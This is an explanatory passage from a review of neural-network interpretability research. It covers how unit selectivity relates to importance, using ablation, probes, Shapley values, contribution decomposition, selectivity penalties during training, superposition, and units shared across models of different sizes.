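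For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, silencing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 percentage points. Some of the smaller losses could be due to chance, because Zhou and colleagues looked for the worst-hit of 365 classes and had only 200 test images for each. If silencing a unit changed whether the network was right on a random 5% of images, helping as often as it hurt, the worst-hit class would still appear to lose about 5 points. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50 test images each, it would appear to lose about 10. Chance can't plausibly explain the bed and waterfall results, where the losses were much larger and were in the classes you would expect from the units' tuning.

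A unit's selectivity is still only loosely related to the largest drop in accuracy that removing it causes for any one class. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, put the correlation at about −0.22. The correlation is negative because a loss counts as a negative change in accuracy, so removing more selective units tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

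Selectivity is a better predictor of which class loses the most accuracy when a unit is silenced. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this class from the unit's selectivity for each class. They trained it on units from three copies of the network, each with different random starting weights, and tested it on units from two other copies. It was right 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a blind guess among 365 classes. A unit's selectivity can therefore indicate which class the unit supports, even when it gives little indication of whether other units support that class too.

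Silencing several units makes the dependence clearer. For each class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit would reduce that class's accuracy most. On average, removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. Because they chose the most damaging units, these figures show how vulnerable a class is to targeted removal, not how much a typical group of ten units contributes.

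Silencing a single unit also did more damage to the worst-hit class than silencing a random combination of units did, so class-specific information is partly aligned with individual units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe a harder test, which would compare units selective for a feature, such as curves, with combinations of units that represent the same feature. This test is harder because a random combination usually represents nothing in particular.

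How much units specialise also depends on how the network is trained. Batch normalisation made AlexNet's units less class-specific but left test accuracy about the same. When Zhou and colleagues applied 50% dropout to the feature maps in the last convolutional layer, the worst class losses became much smaller in that layer but larger in the one before it, as if the specialisation had moved. Overall accuracy was 2% lower. The batch normalisation result is more informative because it suggests that a network can generalise just as well with less specialised units.

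### Selectivity for edges, grammar and sentiment

Units can also be selective for features other than class. Ukita studied selectivity for orientation, which Hubel and Wiesel found in cells in the visual cortex. According to Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Ukita found that silencing orientation-selective feature maps in early layers did more damage than silencing unselective ones, while silencing feature maps in deeper layers had little overall effect. This fits with the CIFAR-10 result if the important early maps there were selective for edges rather than for classes.

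Features that many objects share may be especially useful for generalisation. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper proposes that networks recognise objects in unfamiliar orientations using units tuned to features that familiar and unfamiliar objects have in common. A unit that responded to only one familiar object would not help with this. Networks trained on more familiar objects generalised better, but only to orientations that were two-dimensional rotations of ones they had seen.

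Dalvi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read linguistic properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the activities of units in language and translation networks. They then ranked the units by the weight the classifier gave them. Amjad and colleagues report that some properties were carried by a few units and others were shared among many. Silencing the top-ranked units harmed the labelling of words by grammar and meaning more than silencing the same number of low-ranked units. This is to be expected, since the ranking came from a classifier trained on linguistic labels. It doesn't show whether the network relies on the top-ranked units when it translates or predicts text.

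The "sentiment neuron" illustrates the difference between selectivity and importance. Radford and colleagues found it in 2017 in a network they had trained only to predict text, and its activity tracked whether the text was positive or negative. Leavitt and Morcos recount that when Donnelly and Roegiest later silenced it, the network's ability to detect and label sentiment was barely affected. The network must also have carried enough information about sentiment elsewhere.

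### Why probes pick units that the network can lose

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activities of some of a network's units to find out what information those activities contain. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probes with ablation in four image networks: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class and layer, they measured every unit's selectivity and magnitude. Selectivity here is the plain difference between the unit's average activity for that class and for other classes, and magnitude is its average activity over all images. They sorted the units by these two measures into 16 groups of equal size.

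They then trained a probe on each group, and separately silenced the whole group. They measured the damage by how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the classes, so a fall from first to fourth counted as three.

The probes did best with units that were strongly selective, whether for the class or against it. In all four networks, silencing did the most damage when the units were both selective for the class and highly active, though silencing several other groups also mattered in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2. In AlexNet, silencing the selective and active group in one middle layer pushed the class "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places out of 1,000. The class "junco", a kind of bird, fell by no more than 60 places whichever group was silenced, in any layer.

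Two invented units illustrate the difference between the two methods. Unit P has an activity of 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, and unit Q has an activity of 5 for cats and 4 for everything else. A probe can identify cats perfectly from either unit with a threshold halfway between its two values. If the next layer multiplies each activity by 1, silencing P lowers that layer's input by 1 for cats and changes nothing for other images, whereas silencing Q lowers it by 5 for cats and 4 for other images. Morcos's index is 1 for P and 0.11 for Q, because dividing by total activity removes the effect of size.

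Some of the damage from silencing Q would come from losing its constant activity of 4, which carries no information about cats. Hayne and colleagues always set silenced units to zero. Holding them at their average activity instead would have preserved the constant part and better shown how much the network depends on the signal.

The choice of zero also helps explain why units selective against a class seemed not to matter. A unit that is active for everything except cats is already close to zero on cat images, so setting it to zero changes very little. Yet a probe can use that low activation to identify cats. Hayne and colleagues measured damage only on images of the class in question, so their test would miss such a unit's contribution if it helps prevent the network from misclassifying dogs as cats.

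Large weights also predict a unit's importance to some extent. Barrett and colleagues describe the sum of the absolute weights as one of the best signals of a feature map's importance, and in AlexNet it was the only property Zhou and colleagues tested that correlated with larger losses of overall accuracy. But neither weights nor activity can define importance, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights makes it twice as active without changing the network's output. A sound measure has to combine a unit's activity with its effect on later units.

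### Redundancy and the trouble with single ablations

Ablating units one at a time, however accurately the effects are measured, undervalues units that have copies, because each copy looks dispensable while another is intact. Amjad and colleagues therefore used cumulative ablation, in which units already silenced stay silenced as more are added. They trained small, fully connected networks, with 50 per setting on each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 35 per setting on CIFAR-10. They ranked the units by several measures, including class selectivity and mutual information with the class, and silenced them in order from either end of the ranking. If a measure identifies important units, silencing the low-ranked ones first should do little harm.

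When all the units of an MNIST network were ranked together, silencing those with the least information about the class did more damage than silencing units at random. Within a single layer, however, the more selective and more informative units were more important, at least in networks that use the most common type of unit, which outputs zero when its summed input is negative.

A relationship that reverses when groups are combined is known as Simpson's paradox. These invented figures show how it can happen:

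| Layer | Selectivity of three units | Damage when silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 5, 6, 7 points |
| Late | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 1, 2, 3 points |

Within each layer, removing a more selective unit does more damage, so the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is 1. Across all six units the correlation is −0.54, because units in the late layer are more selective but removing them does less damage. In Amjad's networks, selectivity and information generally increased with depth, so removing units in order of either measure across the whole network, starting with the lowest, removes much of the first layer first.

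Amjad and colleagues consider their results compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues (2018), which is convincing when units from different layers are analysed together. But Morcos and colleagues also found a negative relationship between selectivity and importance within the early layers of their CIFAR-10 networks, which mixing layers can't explain. Those networks were convolutional, unlike Amjad's, and the difference could be due to early feature maps that every class needs.

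Redundancy may also explain why later layers tolerate the loss of selective units so well. By the data processing inequality, a layer as a whole can't contain more information about the class than the layer before it. Yet Amjad and colleagues found that individual units generally contained more information in deeper layers. If each unit contains more information but the total hasn't grown, the units probably share more of it. The most clearly tuned units would then also have the most substitutes.

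Experiments on pairs of units support this. Meyes and colleagues silenced units singly and in pairs in a small MNIST network. According to Amjad and colleagues, removing a pair often did more damage than the two individual removals combined, as one would expect if the units were partly redundant.

Cumulative ablation shows that a group of units matters, but not how much each unit contributes. Its results also depend on the order in which units are removed. If a network has several copies of a unit, the last one removed appears vital and the earlier ones useless, even though they may be identical.

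### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

In the 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit fairly among players who earn something together in a game. Each player's credit is the amount they add, on average, if the players join in a random order. When researchers apply this method to a network, the players are units and what they earn together is usually accuracy.

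If two units, A and B, are duplicates, accuracy might be 0.5 with neither and 0.9 with either or both. Adding A first raises accuracy by 0.4, and adding B then changes nothing. Adding B first reverses these contributions. Each unit's Shapley value is its average contribution across the two orders, which is 0.2, whereas silencing either one in the intact network doesn't change accuracy. The two Shapley values add up to 0.4, the pair's total contribution.

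For a network with $n$ units, the Shapley value of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[V(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}) - V(S_i(R))\right]$$

where $R$ runs through all $n!$ orders, $S_i(R)$ is the set of units that come before unit $i$ in that order, and $V$ is the network's accuracy with only the listed units working. This is close to the cumulative ablation that Morcos and colleagues used. If you silence units in random order and write down the loss at each step, a unit's average loss over all possible orders is its Shapley value.

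The Shapley value is the only method with all four of the properties that Shapley required. The units' values add up to the total gain. Units that always contribute equally get equal values, and a unit that never adds anything gets zero. A unit's value for the sum of two scores is the sum of its values for each score. This last property could help in studying generalisation, since a unit's value for training accuracy minus its value for test accuracy would be its share of the generalisation gap. A unit worth 5 points in training and 1 point on the test set would account for 4 points of the gap.

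Shapley values don't reveal whether units replace each other or depend on each other. Compare the duplicates with two partners that are useful only together:

| Pair | Neither | One unit | Both | Loss when one is silenced | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Partners | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Single ablation misses the duplicates' contribution and counts the partners' contribution twice, since removing either partner causes a loss of 0.4 and the pair contributes only 0.4 in total. The Shapley value gives the right total for each pair, but it gives all four units the same score. To tell duplicates from partners, a researcher needs both measures or a separate analysis of pairs.

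Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to networks of several sizes. Even 200 units can join in about $10^{375}$ orders, so they estimated the values from a random sample of orders. Their smallest networks classified MNIST digits using a single layer of hidden units between the input and the output. They trained some without regularisation and others with an L1 or L2 penalty on large weights. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to push many weights to zero, while the L2 penalty adds up their squares.

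In networks with 200 hidden units, silencing the 40 with the highest Shapley values reduced the accuracy of the penalised networks to chance, most clearly under L1. The unpenalised networks still got about 50% right. Silencing the other 160 instead did not lower accuracy in the penalised networks and lowered it slightly in the unpenalised ones. The penalties had therefore made the networks depend on a few units, which Dixit and colleagues call hubs.

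They measured this concentration with an index. If $c_i$ is the Shapley value of unit $i$, its share is $p_i = c_i^2/\sum_j c_j^2$, and the index for $N$ units is

$$D = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

The index $D$ is 1 when all units contribute equally and 0 when only one contributes. For four units with values of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, squaring gives shares of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, and $D$ is 0.23. Squaring makes the contributions look more concentrated than they are, since the larger unit accounts for 75% of the unsquared total. In the experiments, $D$ fell as networks grew, and fell further with either penalty.

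Under the L1 penalty, the most important units were generalists. These hubs each contributed to several digits, while most other units contributed very little. Units with larger weights also tended to have higher Shapley values under the penalties, especially L1. Without a penalty, weights and Shapley values were almost uncorrelated in networks of up to 50 units, so how well weights indicate a unit's importance depends on how the network was trained.

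These results appear to conflict with the finding by Doimo and colleagues that weight decay, which is essentially an L2 penalty, helps wide networks form many copies of the same features. A network with spare copies shouldn't collapse when it loses 40 of its 200 units. The two groups used different networks and data, and the strength of the penalty could matter too. The concentration also doesn't show that hubs improve generalisation. All of Dixit's networks were more than 90% accurate, and the unpenalised ones survived targeted damage best.

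Dixit and colleagues also analysed Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight "experts" each. An expert is a subnetwork of many units, and the model uses two per layer for each word or piece of a word. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model was about 65% accurate. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14 points, and removing a single high-contributing expert lowered it by about as much. Removing the 40 experts that contributed most reduced accuracy to zero.

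The calculation took just under nine days on one A100, a powerful data-centre chip. The researchers had to reduce the precision of the model's parameters to speed it up, and they sampled only 1,000 orders. Each order can require 256 measurements, one for every expert, for a total of up to 256,000. Treating every unit in such a model as a player would be infeasible with this approach.

A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution when units are added to the network in random order. The unit is equally likely to join at any point, so in about half of the comparisons most of the other units are missing. The network was never trained with so few units present. The Shapley value can therefore depend largely on how the unit behaves in badly damaged networks, and this may have little to do with its role in the intact one.

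### Contribution decomposition

Researchers can also estimate what a unit does without removing anything from the network. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) start from neuroscience's distinction between a cell's receptive field, which is what it responds to, and its projective field, which is the effect it has on later cells. A unit's contribution depends on both, but selectivity describes only the receptive field.

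The simplest version multiplies a unit's activity $h_j$ by the sensitivity of the output $y$ to that activity:

$$\text{contribution}_j = h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

A unit's contribution is its activity multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that activity. If the activity is 2 and the rate is −0.3, the contribution is −0.6. Doubling the activity and halving the outgoing weights leaves this product unchanged, so the measure avoids the problem with using weights or activity alone. A negative contribution means the unit counts against the answer, however active it is.

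This version can still miss duplicates. Suppose two units both have an activity of 1, and the output is the sum of their activities but can't exceed 1. A small change in either unit makes no difference to the output, so the formula gives both a contribution of 0. The standard method of Melander and colleagues, integrated gradients, averages the sensitivity as the input changes gradually from a blank baseline to the real image. If both activities rise steadily from 0 to 1, the output rises with them until it reaches 1 at the halfway point, then stops changing. Each unit therefore gets a contribution of 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

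Melander and colleagues measured how much each feature map in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, contributed to the network's top answer for each of 50,000 ImageNet images that were not in its training set. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs its input from a few active parts, to find groups of feature maps that tend to contribute together. They call these groups modes.

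In every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer feature maps than activity was, and contributions became more concentrated in deeper layers. Many active maps therefore had little effect on the answer. In early layers, a map that contributed strongly in favour of an answer in some parts of the image usually contributed strongly against it in others. This relationship was weaker in later layers.

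To test the modes, Melander and colleagues silenced the feature maps that had the most weight in them. For the "black widow" class, silencing 2% of the maps greatly reduced accuracy on it and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected maps, the network could recognise little else. Across the 1,000 classes, they could remove a class by silencing fewer maps if they chose the maps by contribution rather than by activity. These tests are better evidence than the contributions alone, which explain whatever answer the network gives, including a wrong one.

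The method was less effective on a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them together, but one result there gives another reason not to infer a unit's role from its selectivity alone. In the deeper half of the network, silencing units whose activity was associated with a class harmed performance on other classes more than on that class. Melander and colleagues suggest that these units respond to the class but work against it, as some inhibitory neurons respond to a visual feature and suppress it. If so, anyone judging the units only by their tuning would conclude that they support the class they suppress.

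The calculations for ResNet-50 took about 4.1 hours on one graphics processor with integrated gradients and 1.3 hours with a version of the simpler formula. Training the autoencoder added three to seven minutes per layer. This is far less than the nine days for Mixtral, though Mixtral is a much larger model and the two methods measure different things. Melander and colleagues also timed the first step on Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.44 billion parameters. Each short text took about 0.7 seconds with the simpler formula and 8 seconds with integrated gradients. They have not yet tried to find modes in a language model.

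## Do networks need to learn selective units?

Image classifiers can work well with much less class selectivity than they normally develop, and at least one generalises better with less. Researchers found this by changing how they trained the networks, because silencing selective units in a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn them. Selectivity seems to matter more at the very start of training. In large language models, a small group of units becomes more selective as the models grow, but nobody has shown that this helps the models generalise.

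### A penalty on selectivity

By the time researchers ablate a selective unit, the rest of the network has already adjusted to it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore trained new networks while controlling how selective their units became. They added a term to the loss, the number that training reduces:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

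The sum is the usual measure of classification error. The network gives class $c$ the probability $\hat{y}_c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the sum depends only on the probability given to the correct class. The new term contains $\mu_{SI}$, the mean of the units' selectivity indices. It penalises selectivity when $\alpha$ is negative and rewards it when $\alpha$ is positive.

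Suppose that $\alpha$ is −1, the network gives the right class a probability of 30%, and mean selectivity is 0.35. The classification error is 1.20 and the penalty adds 0.35, so the loss is 1.55. Reducing mean selectivity to 0.22 lowers the loss by 0.13, the same reduction as raising the probability of the right class from 30% to about 34%.

To calculate $\mu_{SI}$, Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, because deeper layers have more units and would otherwise dominate the mean. They left out the output layer, whose units stand for the classes and have to be selective. They could use the index in training because it changes smoothly with the units' activities, which makes it possible to calculate which way to adjust each parameter. The penalised networks also scored lower on a different measure of selectivity that was not used in training.

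This design can distinguish three possibilities. Penalising selectivity should raise test accuracy if selectivity harms generalisation, lower it if networks need selectivity, and leave it unchanged if selectivity is a by-product with no effect of its own.

The main experiment used ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each value of $\alpha$:

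| $\alpha$ | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no reliable difference from ordinary training |

Every selectivity penalty tested between −0.1 and −2.5 improved test accuracy, by just over 2 points at best. Accuracy fell below that of ordinary training only after mean selectivity dropped below about 0.10.

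The results on CIFAR-10 were closer to the third possibility. In ResNet20, another small convolutional network, reducing mean selectivity by 60% (2.5-fold) had no effect on test accuracy. Reducing it about 20-fold, almost to zero, lowered accuracy by about 2%. In a network similar to VGG16, a fivefold reduction lowered accuracy by 0.5% and a tenfold reduction by about 1%. This network was the most sensitive of the three, since even the weakest penalty caused a small but statistically reliable drop in accuracy.

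These figures are means, so a network could still have a few very selective units. A mean of 0.07 could come from 100 units that each score 0.07, or from seven that score 1 and 93 that score 0. Stronger penalties leave room for fewer such units. After the 20-fold reduction, ResNet20's mean selectivity was about 0.011, so fully selective units could make up only about 1% of a typical layer.

Rewarding selectivity made all three kinds of network worse. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward reduced test accuracy, which was only about 25% at $\alpha$ = 5. Leavitt and Morcos had expected extra selectivity to help or make no difference, because selective cells and units are common in brains and artificial networks.

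The reward does not seem to have lowered accuracy by silencing units, although a unit can get a high index by staying silent for almost every image. At a reward of 0.7, accuracy had already fallen, but most units were still active for at least 80% of images. Some units in ResNet20 did go completely silent, but further analysis ruled this out as the cause of the decline.

The gain on Tiny ImageNet seems to have come at least partly from lower selectivity, and not only from making training harder. Many additions to the loss reduce overfitting, whatever they measure, but if that explained the whole gain, a small reward for selectivity should also have helped, and it didn't. The experiment still can't show which consequence of lower selectivity improved the network, because changing every unit's activity changes many other things too.

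### Had the selectivity moved to combinations of units?

A network could keep the selectivity penalty low without making information about classes harder for the next layer to use. Suppose that unit P has an average activity of 1.1 for cats and 1.0 for every other class, and that unit Q has an average of 1.0 for every class. Their selectivity indices are 0.05 and 0. But P − Q averages 0.1 for cats and 0 for every other class, so its index is 1. The next layer can calculate this difference with weights of 1 and −1.

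Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. One used canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of the units in one layer that match weighted sums of the units in another. The distance between two layers is zero if they contain the same information in different mixtures. Because networks trained from different random starting points are never identical, they needed a baseline for this distance. For each penalty, they measured the 190 distances between pairs of the 20 penalised networks, then the 400 distances between penalised and ordinary networks.

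If the penalty had only remixed the units, penalised networks should have been about as far from ordinary networks as from each other. They were further from ordinary networks than from each other at every penalty in ResNet20 and at every penalty except the weakest in ResNet18, and the difference grew with the penalty. The penalty must have changed the activities in a way that remixing can't undo, but this doesn't yet show that the change was in selectivity.

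The other test measured selectivity directly. For each layer, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the set of combinations of units with the highest mean selectivity. They required the combinations to be at right angles to one another so that the search could not return the same one repeatedly. They searched using one set of images and measured selectivity on another. The highest selectivity they found fell as the penalty increased, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single units.

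In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best combinations were about equally selective whatever the penalty. This makes sense, because the output layer has to turn the activities before it into a separate score for each class. A network can therefore delay sorting images by class only until its last layers.

### Selective units early in training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied the first few epochs (passes through the training data) to find out why networks learn class selectivity if they can do without most of it. They used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, treating the first three of the network's four large blocks of layers as early and intermediate layers and the fourth as late.

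Selectivity rose sharply in all four blocks during the first epoch, mostly within the first 2,000 batches of 128 images, or about a fifth of the data. Over the next few epochs, selectivity fell quickly in the first three blocks, then settled at an index of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. It stayed high in the fourth block, at about 0.7.

Ranadive and colleagues then silenced units at different points in training, either in random order or starting with the most selective. To compare a barely trained network with a fully trained one, they expressed accuracy as a percentage of its value before silencing. In the first and third blocks, silencing selective units reduced accuracy more early in training than later. The trend was less clear in the second block. In the fourth, selective units remained important throughout training.

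Even at the start, silencing selective units in the first three blocks did less damage than silencing random ones. The experiment therefore shows that early selective units matter more than late ones, but not that they matter more than other units.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units form early because the network at first behaves almost like a single linear calculation, so all the layers can learn similar, crude rules for telling classes apart. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it, so late layers could use selective units from early ones. In support of this idea, early and late layers responded to images much more similarly during the first few epochs than afterwards. This similarity coincides with the rise in selectivity, but the measurements don't show that it causes the rise.

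The most direct evidence comes from penalising selectivity at different times. Ranadive and colleagues applied the loss from 2020 to the first three blocks, with a very strong penalty of $\alpha$ = −20:

| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start, and never removed | clearly worse, with no recovery after 60 epochs |
| From any point between epochs 1 and 5 onwards | close to ordinary training |
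| During the first four epochs only | worse at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |

The first epoch was therefore the sensitive period. But Ranadive and colleagues go too far in calling early selectivity essential, because a network penalised for selectivity at the start of training caught up once they removed the penalty.

The strength of the penalty is another reason for caution. A network that guesses blindly among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of about 6.9. If its mean selectivity were 0.4, a penalty with $\alpha$ = −20 would add 8 to the total loss, more than the classification loss. Early training might then go badly because the penalty outweighs the classification loss, and not because the network lacks selective units. Testing this would require an equally strong penalty on something unrelated to selectivity. With $\alpha$ = −1, the strength that worked best for ResNet18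 on Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 learned about as well as usual even when the penalty applied from the start.

Rewarding selectivity in the first few epochs didn't help either, and rewards between 1 and 20 all made the network worse. Both rewards and strong penalties on selectivity also made the network predict a few classes too often at first, so ordinary training may produce roughly the right amount of early selectivity.

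These results are more about learning than about generalisation, because the network with the lasting penalty did worse on its training images as well as on new ones. Early selective units might help a network find useful features quickly without affecting how well those features carry over to new data.

### More features than units

So far, selectivity has meant a preference for one of the labelled classes. A language model has no such classes, and it has to handle far more kinds of pattern than it has units. One proposed solution is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, so many units each carry parts of several features. A feature is anything in the input that the network represents, such as a colour, a grammatical role or a programming language. Researchers call units polysemantic if they respond to several unrelated features and monosemantic if they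 respond to only one.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate superposition with colours. Two units can easily represent red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1), but this leaves no room for green. To fit in all three, the network can spread them evenly around a circle:

$$\text{red} = (1,\,0),\qquad \text{green} = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \text{blue} = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

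The first unit now responds to all three colours and the second to two of them (activities can be negative in this example). To read a colour back, the network multiplies each unit's activity by that colour's value for the unit, adds the products, and replaces negative totals with zero:

| Colours present | Totals for red, green, blue | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
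| Red and green | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| Red, green and blue | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one colour is present, it is recovered perfectly. When two are present, both are identified correctly but at half strength. All three together cancel out, so white looks the same as black. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. In the model that Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse, a network with $d$ units can identify any combination of up to roughly $\sqrt{d}$ active features if the full set of features is well arranged. The limit is higher if the active features are random.

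Because of superposition, the search for selective combinations in ResNet18 may also have been incomplete. Leavitt and Morcos required the combinations to be at right angles to each other, and a layer can't have more of those than it has units. ResNet18's early layers have 64 units, while Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. If such a layer kept some information about every class in superposition, the search could find only part of it.

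### Units that recur as models grow

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to selective units as networks get bigger. They studied Rosetta Neurons, which are units with similar activity patterns across models trained separately by different groups. A unit that appears in several models probably reflects something in the data rather than an accident of one training run.

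They compared pairs of language models of similar size from four families: Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5. The models had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters. For each pair, they did the following:

1. Run the same text, about 10 million words and word pieces, through both models and record the activity of every unit in the layers that process each position separately.
2. Calculate the correlation between every unit in one model and every unit in the other.
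3. Keep two units as a match only if each is the other's closest counterpart.

They repeated the comparison for image models with up to 5 billion parameters, matching models that generate images with models that analyse them.

In both language and image models, the number of shared units followed a power law:

$$R = cN^{p}$$

Here $R$ is the number of shared units, $N$ is the total number of units, $c$ is a constant that depends on the models, and $p$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because $p$ is below 1, larger models have more shared units, but these make up a smaller share of the total. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million units, a 50-fold increase. With $p$ = 0.6, the largest model would have $50^{0.6}$, or about 10.5, times as many shared units as the smallest. Their share of the total would be about a fifth of the share in the smallest model (10.5 / 50 = 0.21).

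The result depends strongly on the exponent $p$. The same growth multiplies the number of shared units by about 7 if $p$ is 0.5 and by more than 15 if it is 0.7. The curves fit the data very closely, but each is fitted to only three to six model sizes, and almost any smooth trend looks like a power law with so few points.

A bigger model has more units to match, so the number of matches might rise by chance. Dravid and colleagues tested this by applying the same procedure to untrained networks with random parameters, and found very few matches and no steady increase with size. They also took trained models and shuffled one model's activities, so that each unit's activity on one piece of text was compared with another unit's activity on a different piece. This left only about 20 to 100 matches, again with no steady increase. The growth therefore depends on training and on similar responses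 to the same input. It also appeared under a looser matching rule and under a stricter one that required a unit to recur in three families.

The shared units became more selective as the models grew, while the others did not. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how strongly each unit's outgoing weights favoured a small number of words over the rest of the vocabulary. For image models, they gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a unit most and asked whether these showed a single coherent feature. The proportion of units that GPT-5.4 judged coherent rose with model size among shared units and fell among the rest.

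Neither measurement is the class selectivity index. A unit's outgoing weights show what it promotes, but not everything that activates it. The top 20 images show only a unit's strongest responses, and Leavitt and Morcos warn in their paper on falsifiable research that such examples can misrepresent how a unit usually behaves. Dravid and colleagues describe the measures as proxies that are useful for comparing groups of units.

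Shared units also became more specialised as the Pythia models got larger. The text that activated them most was increasingly code and mathematics, relative to how common these were in the data. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so the larger ones had not seen more code.

One shared unit in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters responded to the programming language JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its activity to pick JavaScript out of a collection in six programming languages, then trained a GPT-2 model further on the selection. They measured how well that model predicted new JavaScript using perplexity, where lower is better:

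| Training data chosen by | Match with the true JavaScript set (0 to 1) | Perplexity on new JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| A JavaScript unit that was not shared | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| The shared JavaScript unit | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| The true labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The unit's activity identified JavaScript almost perfectly. But the experiment used the unit to choose data for a different model, so it doesn't show that the Pythia model needs the unit to predict JavaScript. The earlier work on probes gives good reason not to assume that it does.

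### A limited budget for clean units

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law as a competition between features for a limited number of units. They rank features by importance, meaning how much each helps the model predict, and assume that importance falls as a power of rank. The feature ranked $r$ has importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1. Each feature also has an isolation score $s_r$, which compares how much of the variation in its best unit comes from that feature with how much comes from everything else. The network then divides its capacity as follows:

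$$\text{maximise } \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how much isolation each unit provides. The logarithm means that separating a badly mixed feature helps a lot, while purifying an already clean one helps only a little. The best division gives each extra bit of capacity to whichever feature gains most from it, until all the features that receive any would gain equally from more. This leads to

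$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features ranked above a cutoff $r_0$, and zero for the rest, which remain in superposition. Take $\beta$ = 2 and suppose that two models will share a unit if its isolation score is at least 3:

| | Smaller network ($r_0$ = 10) | Larger network ($r_0$ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of feature 1 | 99 | 399 |
| Isolation of feature 5 | 3 | 15 |
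| Isolation of feature 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Total capacity used | 145 | 618 |
| Shared units | 5 | 10 |
| Average isolation of shared units | 28 | 61 |

The larger network has twice as many shared units but uses about 4.3 times as much capacity. In very large networks, the number of shared units grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, so an exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.7. The shared units also become more selective on average, because the most important features still receive some of the extra capacity. The model accounts for both the slow growth in the number of shared units and their increased selectivity.

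Dravid and colleagues tested their matching procedure on artificial activities generated from these formulas, and it recovered the expected exponents. This shows that the procedure would detect such a pattern, but not that real networks divide their capacity this way. Nobody has measured $\beta$ separately. Its value is inferred from the observed exponents, so they can't also confirm it. The explanation also assumes that features always outnumber units and that separately trained models rank features similarly. Dravid and colleagues have not derived the result from how training changes a network's parameters.

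### Are these findings in conflict?

The image classifiers lost most of their class selectivity at little cost, whereas the shared units in large models became more selective with size. Both can be true, partly because the experiments measured different units. Leavitt and Morcos controlled the average over all units, while Dravid and colleagues followed a shrinking minority. Here are invented figures for a small and a large model, with selectivity on a scale from 0 to 1:

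| | Share of units that recur | Their selectivity | Selectivity of the rest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Large model | 2.1% | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The shared units become much more selective, yet average selectivity halves.

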